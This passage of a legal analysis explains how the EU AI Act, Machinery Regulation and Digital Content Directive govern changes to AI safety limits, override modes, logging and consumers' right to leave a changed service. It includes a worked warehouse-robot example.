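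Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, and explain how to collect and interpret the logs. The instructions must also describe the maintenance the system needs, including software updates, and any changes the provider had already planned when it first assessed the system against the Act.

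A deployer could therefore learn at purchase that a limit may change within a certain range, but never be notified when it does. Article 13 works well for planned changes but is a poor substitute for a dated notice.

### When the duties begin

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the EU expected the original dates to raise companies' costs too much. The dates are now:

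| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| Digital Content Directive, rules on changes to a service | Contracts made from 1 January 2022 | Unchanged |

Systems already on the market before the AI Act's duties start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. An update to an older system could therefore make Articles 12 to 14 apply to it.

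The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that this leaves a gap. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The confederation is right that nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will transfer the AI Act's safeguards. But it overstates its case in claiming that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, because the Regulation already requires some machines to record their safety decisions.

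### Safety settings and records in the Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, deals with release overrides more directly than the AI Act does. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine must be designed so that neither the operator nor the machine's own learning can change a setting or rule in a way that could create a hazard, which makes these limits hard constraints for users.

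The Regulation allows a special mode for work that requires a machine to run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled. The mode must switch off all other modes, run hazardous functions only while someone holds a control, reduce the risk, and prevent the machine's sensors from triggering hazardous functions. If a machine can't meet all four conditions, the manufacturer has to provide other measures that make the area safe. Hazardous movement stops when the operator lets go of the control, which limits the bypass better than a deadline that somebody must remember.

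The Regulation gives stop commands stronger protection. The emergency stop must work in every mode, and its command must last until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one. This avoids the flaw in Arkin's single override signal, where an earlier stop could later release the weapon, although the Regulation doesn't cover weapons.

The Regulation requires two kinds of record with set periods:

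| Record | Minimum period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Data about interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload | Proving conformity to a national authority that gives reasons for its request |
| Safety decisions by software in machines with "self-evolving" behaviour | One year after collection | The same |

A separate provision requires the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. The machine must also be able to show, in an easily accessible form, which safety software it is running.

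The five-year rule is hard to apply because the Machinery Regulation doesn't define "intervention" and counts the five years from a software upload. Suppose a company uploads software on 1 March 2027 and someone changes a setting on 18 December 2031. On a literal reading, the company need only keep the record of that change until 1 March 2032, less than 11 weeks later. Counting five years from the change would be more sensible. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft standard that covers the tracing log and might settle such details.

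The meaning of "self-evolving" is also disputed. It could cover only machines that keep learning in use, or also machines whose model the manufacturer trained and then froze. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, manufacturers complained that the term was still unclear.

Neither record has to include the reason for a change, and the Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see either one. Even if the forklift in the unions' example kept a full record of its decisions, the driver might be unable to read it.

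The European machine-tool industry asked for more time in CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), which raises concerns that companies and authorities will interpret some requirements differently. IBF Solutions reports that the industry wanted to postpone the rules on evidence and the five-year log to 11 December 2027, and that trade unions opposed a delay. The Omnibus later amended the Regulation without changing its start date, which a subsequent official note from the Northern Ireland Assembly gives as 20 January 2027.

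### When a consumer may leave a changed service

Directive (EU) 2019/770, the Digital Content Directive, covers apps, subscriptions and other digital services for consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession. A company that supplies a service over time may change it beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract, but only under these conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
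2. The consumer pays nothing extra.
3. The company informs the consumer clearly and comprehensibly.
4. If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the company also gives reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The notice has to describe the change, its date and the right to end the contract.

The consumer then has 30 days to end the contract free of charge, counted from the notice or the change, whichever comes later. This right does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and that service still meets the contract.

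Suppose Marta pays €240 for a year of an AI service starting on 1 January and uses it mainly to secure her home network. On 1 June the provider emails her that from 15 June a classifier will block most questions about network security. She has until 15 July to cancel. If she cancels on 30 June, she should get back about €120 for the unused half of the year. A company that bought the same subscription for its staff would not have this right under the directive.

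It is hard to decide whether the effect is minor. The directive's preamble calls for an objective assessment, based on the service's purpose and what is normal for services of that type. A restriction that affects one request in 3,000 is minor for nearly everyone, but it could affect most requests from someone who works on the restricted topic. The provider would stress the effect on the average user, and Marta would answer that the directive refers to the consumer's own use. Her case is stronger if the provider advertised help with home security.

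ChatGPT's safety routing would have been a reasonable test of the third condition. A European subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o could have argued that sending some messages to a stricter model changed the service, and that naming the model only when asked did not inform users clearly. OpenAI could have replied that the switches were temporary and had little effect.

Fable 5's hidden restriction fits the directive less well because it was there from the model's first day. A consumer would have had to rely on the directive's general rules about what people can reasonably expect from a service. The right to leave is also a limited remedy, since it doesn't require the provider to lift or explain a mistaken block.

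California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days. But these frameworks describe how a company manages catastrophic risks, not which actions its system blocks.

### A warehouse robot under the three laws

Suppose a Dutch warehouse buys a new pallet robot in March 2027. The robot uses a trained camera system to detect people up to 2 metres ahead, and its software limits its speed to 1 metre per second. In December, a supervisor wants to raise the limit to 2 metres per second for one busy shift. The following April, the manufacturer sends an update that sets the limit at 1.4 metres per second for every customer.

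The stopping distance is v × t + v² / 2a, where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs:

| Speed limit | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.8 m |
| 1.4 m/s | 1.4 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.6 m |

At the supervisor's speed, the robot could hit a person it had detected 2 metres away, so the Machinery Regulation requires a design that prevents this change. If the supervisor has a technician bypass the speed limit, and the robot then needs new guards to be safe, the warehouse company may legally become the robot's manufacturer and have to prove that the robot is safe.

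The manufacturer could instead meet the supervisor's need with a faster mode for use in an aisle behind locked gates, because the Regulation lets autonomous machines work in an enclosed zone as an alternative to detecting people. The supervisor would clear the aisle, lock the gates and select the mode. The constraint would be soft only where nobody could walk in front of the robot.

The supervisor couldn't raise the limit from a remote supervision screen. The Regulation allows a person to use it only to stop the robot, start it or move it to safety, and only if the robot's protective devices are working and the person can see its working area. The robot must also keep performing its safety functions itself. If it stops because it has mistaken a hanging coat for a person, a remote start won't make it drive past, so somebody will have to move the coat.

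The robot must record any change to its speed setting, but it need not record who ordered the change or why. The warehouse should therefore keep its own override log with the supervisor's name, the aisle, the times and the reason.

The AI Act adds little for this robot. Articles 12 to 14 don't apply to it directly, and the requirements that replace them by August 2028 would presumably govern new robots. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must reflect the Act's rules on system design and providers in those requirements, but the list of rules to reflect omits Article 26, which contains most of the deployer's duties. Those include assigning trained overseers, keeping logs for six months and telling workers before a high-risk system is introduced. The Digital Content Directive doesn't apply either, because the warehouse is a business rather than a consumer.

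The April update is easier to justify, since the robot can still stop within 2 metres. The manufacturer has to cover the new limit in its risk assessment, and the robot has to record the new software version. UN Regulation 156 lists what a vehicle's user should be able to learn before an update, but the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent list. The warehouse could therefore look up the software version without learning that the robot now drives 40% faster.

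A separate law on work equipment, Directive 2009/104/EC, requires employers to make workers aware of changes to equipment in their immediate work area, even if they don't use it. The employer must therefore tell the people who walk the aisles about the new speed, and can do so only if the manufacturer has explained the update. The warehouse should require that explanation in the purchase contract.
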